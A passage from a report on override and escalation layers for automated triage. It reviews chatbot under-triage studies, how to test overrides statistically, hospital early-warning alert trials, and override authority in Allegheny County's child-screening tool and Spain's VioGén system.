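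A separate component that triggers the override might scan the user's message, in which a table of normal results surrounds the sentence about pills, or the model's reply, which in one example reassured the user that the results were normal. The two designs would need different fixes. If the component scans the reply, the override depends on the same output it should be checking.

The reply by Fraile Navarro and colleagues has little bearing on the banner. They tested models directly, without the ChatGPT Health product, so no banner could appear. Their main objection is to how graders turn advice into a letter, and recording whether a banner appeared doesn't require that step. The exam-style prompt might have made the banner rarer overall, but both versions of the pills case used that format, so it alone cannot explain a change from 16 to 0.

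Even a reliable banner would be a weak fallback action, because it gives the user a link and nobody receives the case unless the user makes contact.

### Averages hide the severe cases

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for late-life depression*, tested three consumer chatbots in July 2026 with 90 questions about depression in older people. A third were high-risk and called for immediate emergency or psychiatric help. Two psychiatrists rated the answers without knowing which chatbot had produced them. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports a similar test with 150 questions about breathing problems, 50 of them high-risk. Both papers report under-triage rates for all questions and for high-risk questions alone.

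| Test and chatbot | Under-triage, all questions | Under-triage, high-risk questions |
|---|---|---|
| Depression, ChatGPT | 10.0% | 16.7% |
| Depression, Gemini | 15.6% | 26.7% |
| Depression, Doubao | 22.2% | 36.7% |
| Breathing, ChatGPT | 4.7% | 8.0% |
| Breathing, Gemini | 9.3% | 16.0% |
| Breathing, Grok | 13.3% | 22.0% |

Xiao and colleagues also counted severe under-triage, which means advice at least two levels too low, or advice to wait or stay at home when the person needed emergency help. ChatGPT gave 2 such answers (2.2 percent), Gemini gave 4 (4.4 percent) and Doubao gave 7 (7.8 percent). All 13 were answers to high-risk questions, so the rates among the 30 high-risk questions were 6.7, 13.3 and 23.3 percent.

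The gap would be wider in ordinary use, where high-risk questions are presumably much rarer than one in three.

Chatbots that recognised an emergency did not always give adequate advice. For the 30 high-risk questions, Xiao and colleagues checked each answer for five steps: recognising the danger, recommending immediate help, advising that the person not be left alone, involving a relative or other trusted person, and reducing access to medicines or other means of harm. ChatGPT included all five in 12 answers (40.0 percent), Gemini in 8 (26.7 percent) and Doubao in 4 (13.3 percent). The answers most often missed the last three steps.

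An override layer could fill this gap more easily than it could detect the emergency. Once triggered, it can show instructions that clinicians approved in advance, so none of the steps depend on what the model writes. The researchers rated only the chatbots' text, so the results don't show whether any of these products displayed a crisis banner.

Chatbots can also give different answers to the same question. When Xiao and colleagues repeated 30 of the questions about a week later, the recommended urgency changed drastically for 1 question with ChatGPT, 2 with Gemini and 4 with Doubao. A drastic change was one of at least two levels, or one between emergency care and routine or home care. A single correct answer is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot will answer correctly for the next patient with the same problem.

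### Triage tools with real patients

Written cases can't show what people do with the advice. In *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026) searched for studies of real patients published between January 2015 and November 2025. They found four, all of which tested tools with fixed rules or decision trees. None tested machine learning or generative AI.

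The tools under-triaged between 2 and 17.2 percent of patients, but the studies defined the error differently. The Finnish study that reported 17.2 percent also classed 97.6 percent of its results as safe, because it counted many cases of mild under-triage as acceptable. Alamoudi and colleagues combined three of the studies and found a pooled under-triage rate of 5.0 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0 to 92 percent.

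These studies included few emergencies. One tool recognised all 10 emergencies in its study. Another gave emergency-level advice to 14 of the 16 patients who went to an emergency department within the next 48 hours. No study reported serious harm from the tools, but none systematically assessed adverse events, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that the tools are safe.

One result concerns the last of the four links, the response. In a US study of a COVID-19 tool, 53 percent of patients the tool rated as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. Some may not have needed to, some may have sought help elsewhere, and some may not have followed the advice. Failure to follow advice matters less for an override that sends the case to a responder.

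### How to test an override

These studies suggest several rules for testing an override layer. The most basic is to report the severe cases it misses separately from its other results. In the earlier example of 9,000 decisions, 10 of them severe, a layer that never fired would be right 99.9 percent of the time but would miss all 10 severe cases.

A test of an override needs to report both the share of severe cases it misses and the share of other cases it escalates needlessly. The first figure is not enough, because an override that always escalates misses no severe cases. The mix of cases also affects a score. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* gives an overall accuracy of 89.11 percent for six models, but half of its 50 vignettes were emergencies, so a program that sent everyone to the emergency department would have scored 50 percent.

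Next, testers should change one irrelevant detail at a time and check whether the layer still fires. The pills case comes close to this but does not isolate the cause, because the version with test results also included vital signs, an examination section and a sentence saying the results had just appeared in a patient portal. Any of these, or the extra length alone, might have stopped the banner from appearing. A better test would add each element separately to the same message and include a version with harmless text of the same length.

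Clinicians have to agree that a detail is irrelevant before a test varies it. A normal thyroid test is irrelevant to whether someone with suicidal thoughts needs a helpline, but a blood-sugar reading matters in ketoacidosis. Other people's opinions are a useful detail to vary. In cases where two levels of urgency were acceptable, ChatGPT Health's recommendations shifted 13.3 percent of the time with remarks such as a friend's reassurance, compared with 3.3 percent without them. The remarks did not increase under-triage in the clear urgent and emergency cases.

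Testers should also check that added severity never makes the layer less likely to fire. If case B is the same as case A with one more danger sign, then

P(fire | B) ≥ P(fire | A)

The seven suicide scenarios can't test this properly, because they differ in age, circumstances and wording as well as severity. A proper test would begin with one message and add to it in steps: suicidal thoughts, then a method, then access to the means, then an intention to act tonight. Because answers vary between attempts, testers would have to run each step many times.

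The ketoacidosis results look like a failure of this kind. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 16 responses when it was given only symptoms, but in only 11 when it was also given blood results that confirmed ketoacidosis. Confirming ketoacidosis should not have reduced the urgency, because even mild ketoacidosis is an emergency under the guidelines that the study used. This holds even if the blood values, which were only moderately abnormal, made the case look milder.

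Some triggers meet this requirement by design. If a rule fires whenever a message mentions an overdose plan, adding a table of blood results cannot stop it. The same is true of a set of rules if any one can activate the layer and none can cancel another. But these triggers cause more false escalations, for instance when someone asks about an overdose plot in a novel. A learned trigger needs more testing because it has no such guarantee unless its designers build one in.

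### How many severe cases a test needs

Suppose an override has a true miss rate of p, and testers try it on n independent severe cases. The chance that they see no misses is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n when n is large

With no misses in 300 cases, the 95 percent upper bound on the miss rate is about 1 percent. If the true rate were higher, testers would see no misses in 300 cases less than 5 percent of the time. To lower the bound to 0.1 percent, they would need 3,000 cases without a miss. With one miss in n cases, the bound is about 4.7/n, so they would need roughly 475 cases to keep it at 1 percent. By the exact formula, the symptom checker that recognised 10 of 10 emergencies could still have a miss rate of up to 26 percent.

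The cases must also be independent, and 16 variants of one vignette are not. One referee made this point in the *Peer Review File*, arguing that 960 responses do not amount to 960 tests if the variations barely affect the output. A standard correction for clustered data is

effective number = N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here N is the number of responses, m is the number per vignette, and ρ measures how alike the responses to one vignette are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The counts for the four emergency vignettes give a ρ of about 0.6. The 64 responses therefore carry about as much information as 64/10, or about 6, independent cases. This estimate is rough because it rests on only four vignettes.

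If ChatGPT Health had answered all 64 correctly, the upper bound on its failure rate would have been about 4.6 percent with each response treated as independent, but 53 percent with only the four vignettes treated as independent. Even 53 percent is generous, because the vignettes come from only two scenarios, and counting just the scenarios raises the bound to 78 percent. The four vignettes were enough to reveal a failure, but even a perfect score on them could not have shown that the tool was safe.

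The same reasoning weakens the good result for textbook emergencies. There were no errors in 128 responses, which would put the 95 percent upper bound on the error rate at 2.3 percent if the responses were independent. But they came from only four scenarios, and four independent successes give an upper bound of 53 percent.

The choice of cases matters as much as the number. If Ramaswamy and colleagues had pooled the textbook emergencies with the original ones, the under-triage rate would have been 33 of 192, or 17 percent, instead of 51.6 percent. Neither figure estimates how often ChatGPT Health fails in real emergencies, because the scenarios were not a random sample of them. A hospital that wants a 1 percent bound for both sudden and slowly developing emergencies needs 300 cases of each.

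Testers also have to deliberately look for severe cases. In the original study, 2 of the 30 scenarios were clear emergencies, so a test with the same ratio would need 4,500 scenarios to include 300 emergencies.

Testers need still more cases to measure how often an override misses the severe cases that the policy gets wrong. If the policy misses 1 severe case in 10, they need 3,000 severe cases to find 300 of its failures. They can save work by testing the policy and the override together. If 300 severe cases all reach a responder in time, the combined miss rate is probably below 1 percent, although the test won't show how much the override contributed.

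The retest after each update also needs severe cases that are new to the model. Ramaswamy and colleagues have published all 60 of their vignettes, which lets others check the work, but developers may train later models on them. A good score on those vignettes would then be weaker evidence that a model handles severe cases well.

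## Hospital trials of automatic escalation

The best field evidence on whether anyone responds when an override fires comes from hospital wards. Written test cases cannot show this. Patients on wards often get worse over several hours while staff wait for the next round of checks or assume that a colleague has already called for help. Researchers have tried several remedies on real patients, some in randomised trials.

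The oldest remedy for inaction on hospital wards is a team that staff can call before a patient's heart stops. Liverpool Hospital in Sydney set up the first medical emergency team in 1989, and many hospitals now have one, often called a "rapid response team". *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems*, a systematic review, separates the "afferent limb" (the ward staff who spot the patient and make the call) from the "efferent limb" (the critical-care staff who respond). These systems correct inaction by humans, so they provide only indirect evidence about overrides for AI systems.

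### A single-sign rule on top of a total

British hospitals must have an escalation policy based on an early warning score, as Bonnici, Gerry and colleagues (2016) note in *Evaluation of the effects of implementing an electronic early warning score system*. The score turns a patient's vital signs into points. The Royal College of Physicians published the current national version, the National Early Warning Score 2 (NEWS2), in 2017. Nurses give up to 3 points each for breathing rate, blood oxygen, blood pressure, pulse, temperature and alertness, and add 2 points if the patient is on extra oxygen.

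| Result | Response | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Total 0 to 4, no sign scoring 3 | Ward nurse decides | Within 4 to 12 hours |
| Any one sign scoring 3 | Urgent review by the ward's doctors | Within 1 hour |
| Total 5 or 6 | Urgent review by staff skilled in acute illness | Within 1 hour |
| Total 7 or more | Emergency assessment by a critical-care team | Continuous monitoring |

Suppose a patient takes 26 breaths a minute and all her other signs are normal. Her breathing rate scores 3, so her total is 3, which falls in the low band. If the nurse went by the total alone, the next check could be four to six hours away. But because a single sign scored 3, the nurse must ask the doctors for an urgent review now.

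The single-sign rule overrides the total score. A low total amounts to "no action", but the rule forces escalation whenever one sign is extreme, however normal the others are. The heart patient's oxygen reading of 86 percent would score 3 and trigger the rule too.

The total score and the rule for a single sign cover different dangers, but both can miss the same patient. A breathing rate of 24 breaths a minute, a pulse of 100 and an oxygen level of 95 percent score 2, 1 and 1. The total is 4 and no sign scores 3, so neither threshold is met. One more breath a minute would raise the breathing score to 3 and the total to 5, which would meet both.

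The rule would also fire every day for some patients with lung disease, whose oxygen is always low. NEWS2 has a second oxygen scale for patients who need a lower target, and on that scale an oxygen saturation of 86 percent scores only 1. This prevents many false escalations, but if somebody selects the second scale for the wrong patient, the override does not fire in a real emergency.

### Leaving the call to ward staff

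A rule about when to call for help achieves little if staff don't follow it. In *Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system*, the MERIT study investigators (2005) randomly assigned 12 Australian hospitals to introduce an emergency team and 11 to continue as before. The first group trained staff for four months and then ran the teams for six. *Baseline hospital performance and the impact of medical emergency teams* defines the outcome as cardiac arrests, unplanned admissions to intensive care and unexpected deaths, excluding arrests and deaths among patients with a do-not-resuscitate order.

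Hospitals with medical emergency teams had 5.31 of these events per 1,000 admissions, compared with 5.86 at the other hospitals, a difference that chance could easily explain. But staff called the team for only 30 percent of the patients who met the calling criteria and later went to intensive care. *Do medical emergency teams improve the outcomes*, a commentary on the trial, lists this low call rate among the likely reasons for the result and adds that 23 hospitals may have been too few to detect a benefit.

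*Effect of the medical emergency team on long-term mortality following major surgery* reports 48.7 calls per 1,000 patients at another hospital, after 12 months of preparation. The MERIT trial had 8.7 calls per 1,000 admissions, after four months of preparation. Surgical patients at the other hospital had lower long-term mortality once the team was in place. The study covers surgical patients at one hospital, so the comparison only suggests that more calls would have changed the MERIT result.

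The trial mostly tested whether having a team available helps. If staff call the team for 30 percent of severe patients, even a team that saved everyone it saw would not help the other 70 percent. The outreach hospital would repeat the mistake of relying on staff to call if its override only reminded a coordinator to phone a clinician whenever a patient's oxygen fell below 88 percent.

### Sending the alert past the ward

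Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St. Louis tested automatic alerts twice, with different recipients. In the first test, described in *A trial of a real-time Alert for clinical deterioration* (2013), a model scanned the records of about 20,000 patients on eight wards during 2011. On four randomly chosen wards, it paged the charge nurse, who runs the ward during a shift. The nurse was supposed to assess the patient and phone the doctor, or call the rapid response team if the patient already looked very ill.

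The model identified patients at higher risk, since 10.4 percent of those it flagged died, compared with 1.2 percent of the rest. But the pages made no visible difference. Among flagged patients, 10.6 percent died on the wards that received pages and 10.1 percent on the wards that did not. The researchers didn't check whether the charge nurses phoned the doctors, so it is unclear whether the alerts went unanswered or didn't help even when answered.

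The second test, reported in *A randomized trial of real-time automated clinical deterioration alerts* (Kollef, Chen and colleagues, 2014), sent alerts to a rapid response nurse's phone instead of to the ward. The nurse had no other patients and had instructions to respond within 20 minutes. The trial randomly assigned 571 flagged patients to have their alerts sent or hidden.

The alerts changed some of what staff did. The response nurse phoned the patient's own doctor in 28.7 percent of cases, compared with 19.6 percent when the alert was hidden, and more patients received continuous oxygen monitoring. Hospital stays averaged 8.4 days with the alert and 9.4 days without it. But death rates were similar, at 7.3 percent with the alert and 7.7 percent without it, and almost equal shares of the two groups went to intensive care.

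That is weak evidence that alerts don't save lives, because the 95 percent confidence interval runs from halving the odds of death to raising them by about three quarters. A trial would need about 6,250 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a one-sixth drop from a death rate of 7.7 percent.

Kaiser Permanente Northern California, a health system with 21 hospitals, built a longer chain and studied it on a much larger scale. Escobar, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, describe how it works:

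1. Every hour, a model estimates each ward patient's risk of dying or needing an unplanned move to intensive care within 12 hours.
2. If the risk reaches 8 percent, a specially trained nurse outside the hospital reviews the patient's record.
3. That nurse contacts a rapid response nurse at the hospital, who carries out a structured assessment and contacts the patient's doctor.
4. The doctor can start rescue treatment, ask for an urgent palliative care consultation, or both.
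5. The remote nurse keeps following the case and checks that staff complete the steps.

Nineteen hospitals adopted the system one after another between August 2016 and February 2019. Escobar and colleagues studied hospitalisations that reached the alert threshold, comparing 15,487 after adoption with 28,462 before it, when no alert went out. Mortality within 30 days was 15.8 percent with the system and 20.4 percent without it. After adjustment for the patients' illnesses and for trends over time, the risk of death was 16 percent lower with the system (95 percent confidence interval, 10 to 22 percent). A benefit of that size is well within the range that Kollef and colleagues could not rule out.

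Smaller studies have also tested sending readings directly to the response team. Subbe, Duller and Bellomo (2017), in *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients*, connected monitors in two areas of a British hospital to its response team. Notifications rose from 405 to 524, and deaths fell from 173 among 2,139 patients to 147 among 2,263. In *Tele-Rapid Response Team (Tele-RRT)*, Balshi, Al-Odat and colleagues (2022) report that resuscitations at a hospital in Riyadh fell from 3.8 to 2.3 per 1,000 inpatient days after automatic scores replaced nurses' calls. Both studies compared one period with a later one, so other changes between the periods could have contributed.

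The most recent large study has the same weakness. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* describes a 2026 study of 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 New Jersey hospitals. These hospitals use the Epic Deterioration Index, a machine-learning score that updates every 15 minutes and automatically alerts the rapid response team when a patient enters the highest-risk group. Mortality fell from 23.1 to 18.6 percent after the hospitals introduced the index.

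The share of high-risk stays in which the response team was activated rose from 25.3 to 37.5 percent. Even with automatic alerts, more than six in ten of these stays had no recorded activation. The team may have looked at some of those patients and decided that they needed nothing more, but an automatic notification still does not force a response.

### A warning that nobody had to answer

CONCERN, a machine-learning model that estimates risk from how nurses keep records, had one of the largest effects on deaths, though it did not force escalation. A worried nurse checks a patient more often and writes more notes than hospital policy requires, sometimes long before the vital signs change much. Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues tested the model in 74 hospital units, half of them chosen at random to see its estimates (*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early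 Warning System*, 2024). *Nature Medicine* published the trial in April 2025, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*.

In the units with CONCERN, every nurse and doctor treating a patient saw a green, yellow or red icon beside the patient's name. No alarm sounded, and the rules for escalating care were the same in both groups. After adjustment, the risk of death was 35.6 percent lower in the CONCERN units. NEJM Journal Watch gives unadjusted death rates of 0.55 percent with CONCERN and 0.95 percent without it, or one fewer death per 250 patients. Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by about a quarter, which suggests that staff acted earlier or more often.

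The units without CONCERN happened to include 12 intensive care units, compared with 9 among the units with CONCERN, and patients in intensive care die more often. The adjusted result accounts for this difference, but the rates of 0.55 and 0.95 percent do not, so comparing them requires caution.

Rossetti and colleagues also stopped following a patient at the first serious event, so the preprint counts a death only if no sepsis, cardiac arrest or unplanned transfer came before it. If CONCERN led staff to transfer more patients who later died, those deaths would not be counted. But at the other group's rates, the CONCERN units would have had about 133 more deaths and 58 fewer transfers than they did. Even if all 58 extra transfers had ended in death, more than half of the difference in deaths would remain.

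A visible warning may help even if no one is required to act on it, at least where several trained people look at it many times a day. The table compares the five programmes.

| Programme | Who receives the warning | What they must do | How researchers compared | Deaths without it | Deaths with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnes-Jewish, 2011 | Ward's charge nurse | Assess the patient and phone the doctor | Random wards | 10.1% | 10.6% |
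| Barnes-Jewish, 2013 | Rapid response nurse | Respond within 20 minutes | Random patients | 7.7% | 7.3% |
| Kaiser Permanente | Remote nurse, then rapid response nurse | Review the record, then assess the patient | Staggered start at 19 hospitals | 20.4% | 15.8% |
| RWJBarnabas | Rapid response team | Assess the patient | Before and after | 23.1% | 18.6% |
| CONCERN | Everyone treating the patient | Nothing beyond existing rules | Random units | 0.95% | 0.55% |

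The death rates can be compared only within a row, because CONCERN's rates cover nearly all patients, the others cover only high-risk patients, and Kaiser's include deaths after discharge. The table also shows no simple ranking of results from optional to compulsory responses. The 20-minute instruction had no measurable effect on deaths and the icon had a large effect, but the instruction trial was about a hundredth the size of the icon trial.

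### How many alerts staff can handle

All these systems miss many patients, partly because their designers wanted to limit the number of alerts. At Barnes-Jewish, the designers kept alerts manageable by choosing a threshold that would catch only about 40 percent of transfers to intensive care. In the 2011 trial, the alerts caught 41.1 percent of transfers, and 15.2 percent of flagged patients needed one. Flagged patients set off an average of 1.8 alerts each, or about one and a half alerts per ward per day. Even at that rate, the researchers considered alert fatigue a serious risk.

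Kaiser's model produces one new alert a day for every 35 patients and catches 49 percent of deteriorations. Its alert threshold is an 8 percent risk of deterioration within 12 hours, which allows up to about 11 false alerts for each correct one. If the outreach hospital's 9,000 daily decisions set off alerts at the same rate, its clinician would face 257 a day, more than one person could clear. Patients at home are healthier than patients on a ward, so the real number should be lower, but the hospital can't assume that a ward's threshold would suit its own staffing.

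Good figures for how often staff dismiss alerts are rare. Escobar and colleagues cite a study by Bedoya and colleagues in which an automated version of the original National Early Warning Score changed neither deaths nor admissions to intensive care. The number of alerts frustrated clinicians, and ward nurses largely ignored the score.

Response times are just as poorly documented. Kollef and colleagues report the 20-minute target but not how often the nurse met it, and Escobar and colleagues could not determine exactly when clinicians acted or what they did. Zhao recommends that evaluations record response times and how staff escalate a case, because a model's accuracy doesn't measure either.

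Hospitals have tried several ways to reduce the burden of alerts on staff. Kaiser's remote nurses screen every alert, so ward staff never see the raw output. This worked for Kaiser, which could spread the nurses' salaries over 21 hospitals, but Escobar and colleagues doubt that many other hospital systems could afford it. A screening nurse can also in effect veto the override by wrongly deciding that an alert is a false alarm.

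A committee at RWJBarnabas found the score too sensitive and adjusted it, according to *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool* in Becker's Hospital Review. The committee then set up green, yellow and red levels, with red starting at a score of 60, and sent alerts to the response team instead of the bedside nurse. CONCERN uses an icon to avoid interruptions, which suits a slow decline better than an emergency that needs somebody within minutes.

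Early warning also lightens the load on staff. Kaiser's alerts give about 12 hours' notice, so nobody has to respond immediately, but the patient may still look well when the nurse arrives. In the 2013 trial at Barnes-Jewish, half of the alerts for patients who later died came at least 200 hours (more than eight days) before death. A nurse making a single visit within 20 minutes of an alert could easily find nothing to treat, which may be one reason the alerts did not reduce deaths. An early alert therefore needs a follow-up check, so that staff don't close the case after one reassuring visit.

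Time spent on flagged patients can also harm other patients, and this harm is part of the burden c in the threshold formula. Escobar and colleagues looked for it among 504,889 hospitalisations that never reached the alert threshold. The adjusted risk of death was 3 percent lower with the programme, with a confidence interval from 7 percent lower to 2 percent higher. But Kaiser's response nurses had no regular patients, so a hospital that took nurses away from other patients to answer alerts might get a different result.

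### Which part of the programme helped

When a hospital introduces alerts, it usually also trains staff, adds nurses and writes a new protocol. If deaths then fall, any of these changes could be the reason. The RWJBarnabas researchers credit the whole combination, including staff education and greater awareness.

The cause of Kaiser's results is equally hard to determine. Escobar and colleagues found no clinically significant differences in how often staff measured vital signs, which treatments they gave or how often patients changed their wishes about resuscitation. They could not identify what had saved lives, and they accept that a broad change in hospital culture might explain the result. They also counted patients with incomplete follow-up as alive. This favours the programme slightly, because every hospital had adopted it by the last month of the study. That month accounts for only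 about one in 15 of the hospitalisations with alerts, too few to explain the whole difference.

The model's accuracy may matter less than the hospital's response to its alerts. When Edelson (2024) compared early warning tools, the Epic Deterioration Index was one of the worst. It had an 80.8 percent chance of ranking a patient who deteriorated above one who did not. The original National Early Warning Score, which needs no machine learning, reached 83.1 percent, and the best model reached 89.5 percent. Yet deaths fell at RWJBarnabas after it built its programme around the Epic index. If the programme caused that fall, a mediocre model can be worth having when the response is well organised.

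Some trial designs isolate the effect of the alert. Kollef and colleagues kept the wards, the staff and the response team the same for both groups, so only the alert differed. The drawback is that the same nurses cared for patients in both groups and may have become more watchful with all of them. Ward staff had also been calling the team more each year, from 121 calls in 2009 to 415 in 2012, which left fewer missed cases for the alert to catch.

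*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* reports on an alert at Stanford Hospital that went to both the patient's nurse and doctor once the Epic index reached 65, with instructions to meet and work through a checklist. The researchers compared patients on either side of the threshold, assuming that a patient who scores 64 is much like one who scores 66 except for the alert. The combined rate of response team calls, transfers to intensive care and cardiac arrests was 10.4 percentage points lower with the alert.

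This comparison tests the alert and the meeting as a pair, and only for patients near the threshold. Its outcome is also ambiguous, because fewer calls to the response team could mean that the early meeting prevented a crisis or that it replaced a call the patient needed. Transfers to intensive care are ambiguous too, since they fell at Kaiser and rose with CONCERN, while deaths fell in both. A hospital testing an override should therefore judge it mainly by deaths and lasting harm.

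### From a ward to a learned policy

Hospital staff also watch the patients on a ward, which limits how far these results apply to a learned policy. Kaiser's model misses 51 percent of deteriorations, but nurses and doctors still notice many of those patients. At the outreach hospital, nobody is watching the patients whom the policy leaves at "no contact". An override that caught 49 percent of the severe cases there could leave nearly all the rest without help. But the same alert might also save more lives there than on a ward, because it would correct more omissions.

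The signals also differ between ward and home. CONCERN depends on nurses who have already begun to worry, so it can speed up the response to their concern but can't replace it. Ward alerts also draw on blood tests and on vital signs that trained staff measure. The heart patient has a finger sensor and an app but no nurse. Zhao argues that evidence about a policy should always be tied to its site, patients, workflow and authority to act, and a home programme differs from a ward in all four.

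The ward trials also leave out the conflicting outputs that every override of a learned policy creates. A nurse who receives a ward alert sees one warning, but the outreach hospital's clinician would see both the policy's "no contact" and the override's "urgent review". A busy clinician might take the policy's choice as a reason to skip the review, especially if the policy is usually right. The hospital could reduce that risk by hiding the policy's choice until the clinician has assessed the patient.

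## Who may override, and what must be recorded

When the policy outputs "no contact" and the override layer outputs "urgent review", someone has to make the final decision. The best evidence on how to divide override authority comes from two public systems, one for child protection in Pennsylvania and one for domestic violence in Spain.

### Five possible holders

| Holder | What they know | How fast they can act | What they risk by acting |
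|---|---|---|---|
| Operator on duty (the on-call clinician) | How the patient sounds and what she says now | Minutes | Blame for a wrong call, and time taken from other patients |
| Supervisor (a senior clinician) | Less about this patient, more about similar cases and today's staffing | Minutes to hours | Delay, if every decision waits for one person |
| Deploying institution (the hospital) | Misses and alert load across all patients | Days to months | Legal liability and the expense of extra staff |
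| Developer of the policy | How the policy behaves at many hospitals, but little about any one patient | Seconds for an automatic rule, days for a human review | Breach of privacy, or a response to a misread situation far away |
| Patient or family | Symptoms, wishes and who else is at home | At once, if they recognise the danger | An unneeded ambulance if they ask for help, or a death if they refuse it |

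It makes sense for the hospital to set the rule in advance and for the on-call clinician to handle each case. The clinician knows the patient best, but she can't tell from her own shifts whether the threshold misses 5 or 15 percent of severe cases. The hospital can count the misses but can't act quickly enough to rescue anyone.

A hospital rarely needs the developer to intervene in individual cases, but the developer of a consumer chatbot may be the only party that knows of a danger, as when OpenAI decided internally not to call the police about a user.

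### Allegheny County: a default that supervisors can reverse

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. When someone reports suspected child neglect or abuse, a call screener decides whether to investigate ("screen in") or close the report ("screen out"). The tool, a model trained on past reports, gives a score from 1 to 20 for the likelihood that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years. When a human chooses not to act here, a learned model can serve as a check on that choice, the reverse of the arrangement at the outreach hospital.

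Under the original rule, described in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), the software labelled a report a "mandatory screen-in" if any child in it had a removal score of 18 or more. The screener then needed a supervisor's approval to close the report. The rule could not apply to the 7.5 percent of reports for which the software had too little information to show a score.

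The rule has since changed. According to the county's Department of Human Services (Allegheny County DHS, 2024), a score of 18 to 20 now triggers a "high-risk protocol" if the household includes a child under 16. The screener sees that label instead of the number, and the software preselects an investigation. A score of 1 to 12 triggers a "low-risk protocol" if every child is 7 or older, and the software preselects the option not to investigate. Supervisors can change either default and "do so regularly". Investigators never see the score, so it cannot sway their findings.

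The available reversal rates predate the current protocols. The county's 2024 summary cites a 2018 study by Chouldechova and colleagues in which supervisors overrode about a quarter of mandatory screen-ins. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports that staff investigated 61 percent of flagged reports between December 2016 and November 2018, which means they closed 39 percent, a higher rate. The tool is still in use, and the department's current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes it as support for professional judgment, not a replacement.

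A reversal isn't necessarily a mistake. *Better Together* (2025), a field experiment with a similar tool in another county, reports that children with the top score of 20 had a 48 percent chance of being removed from home within two years, so about half would stay. For children with a score of 15, the chance of removal was 14 percent.

A software fault in the first deployment allowed a rare test of the staff's judgement. Some database queries wrongly returned zero, so the model treated past events as if they had never happened. Most scores were still right or nearly right. But when the displayed score was wrong, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff were less likely to follow it, even when closing the report required a supervisor's approval. Staff had information from the call itself, which the model did not use. However, the researchers compared the displayed score with the one the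 model should have shown, so the result does not establish that the children were safer.

Before the county had the tool, screeners closed one in four of the highest-risk reports and investigated almost half of the lowest-risk ones. Afterwards, they investigated more of the high-risk reports and fewer of the low-risk ones. It is less clear whether this protected children. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (2023) found that the share of investigated children accepted for services fell by 8 percentage points under a later version of the tool. A similar fall in another class of reports suggests that policy changes were partly responsible. In 2024, Allegheny County DHS still listed an evaluation of the tool's effect on child safety as future work.

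### Letting staff raise a rating but not lower it

Under one-way authority, staff may strengthen a response but may not weaken it. If a tool and a staff member both rate a case, then

final rating = max(tool's rating, staff member's rating)

Suppose the tool underrates 20 of 100 severe cases and staff would underrate 30, with 12 cases in both groups. The one-way rule leaves only those 12 underrated, while letting staff make the final decision would leave 30. However, the one-way rule also causes more false escalations. If the tool overrates 50 mild cases and staff overrate 40, with 10 in common, the rule results in 80 overrated cases.

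Software can also be given one-way authority. In Temporal's *Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides*, a 2026 programming guide, a language model classifies users' posts as "safe", "review" or "block". Fixed rules then check for banned words and contact details, and can raise the verdict to "block" but never lower it. The top level here is a veto, but the outreach hospital could use the same structure with "urgent review" at the top.

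One-way authority needs some other route for bringing ratings down. Otherwise every false escalation stays open, and the caseload at the top only grows.

### VioGén: one-way authority in Spanish policing

VioGén has rated the danger to women from violent partners and former partners in Spain since July 2007. An officer marks each risk indicator on a form as yes, no or don't know. A formula converts the answers into a rating of low, medium, high or extreme, and each rating carries obligatory police protection measures. A rating that is too low leads to protection that is too weak, which counts as inaction here, although VioGén is not a learned policy because its formula does not learn from new data.

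The current rules are in Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025), an order from Spain's interior ministry that took effect on 30 June 2025 with a new version of the system, VioGén-2. Officers may raise the automatic rating if they see signs of danger that the form does not cover. They may not lower it. A rating can fall only when police complete a new assessment, and each level has a deadline:

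| Rating | Next assessment due within |
|---|---|
| Extreme | 72 hours |
| High | 7 days |
| Medium | 30 days |
| Low, with a court order in force | 60 days |
| Low, without one | 90 days |

The one-way rule covers the rating but not the answers on the form. An officer who marks "don't know" for a threat with a weapon might lower the result without overriding the rating. Under the order, officers are supposed to check several sources and keep such answers to a minimum.

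Some warnings bypass the officer's judgement about the rating. The system adds a notice to the police report for the judge and prosecutor if the answers suggest a potentially lethal case, if children may be in danger, or if the man has a record of violence against other women. El Periódico de Ceuta's *Interior endurece y amplia las medidas de control preventivo sobre los agresores* describes the notice about repeat abusers as automatic whatever the rating.

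Officers have rarely used their right to raise a rating. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, quotes officials as saying police accept the rating about 95 percent of the time. The Markup's *Police are looking to algorithms to predict domestic violence* (2022) takes the same figure from an outside audit by the consultancy Eticas, which had limited data. Both reports predate VioGén-2.

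Police accepted low ratings for some women who were later killed. In Madrid in 2022, VioGén rated Lobna Hemid's risk as low, and she went home without further protection. Her husband stabbed her to death seven weeks later, according to Techdirt's *Spain Is Using AI For Domestic Violence Risk Assessment* (2024). By 2024, current or former partners had killed at least 247 women whom VioGén had assessed. A judicial review covered 98 of these killings, and The Star reports that 55 of the women had been rated low or "negligible", which was then the level below low.

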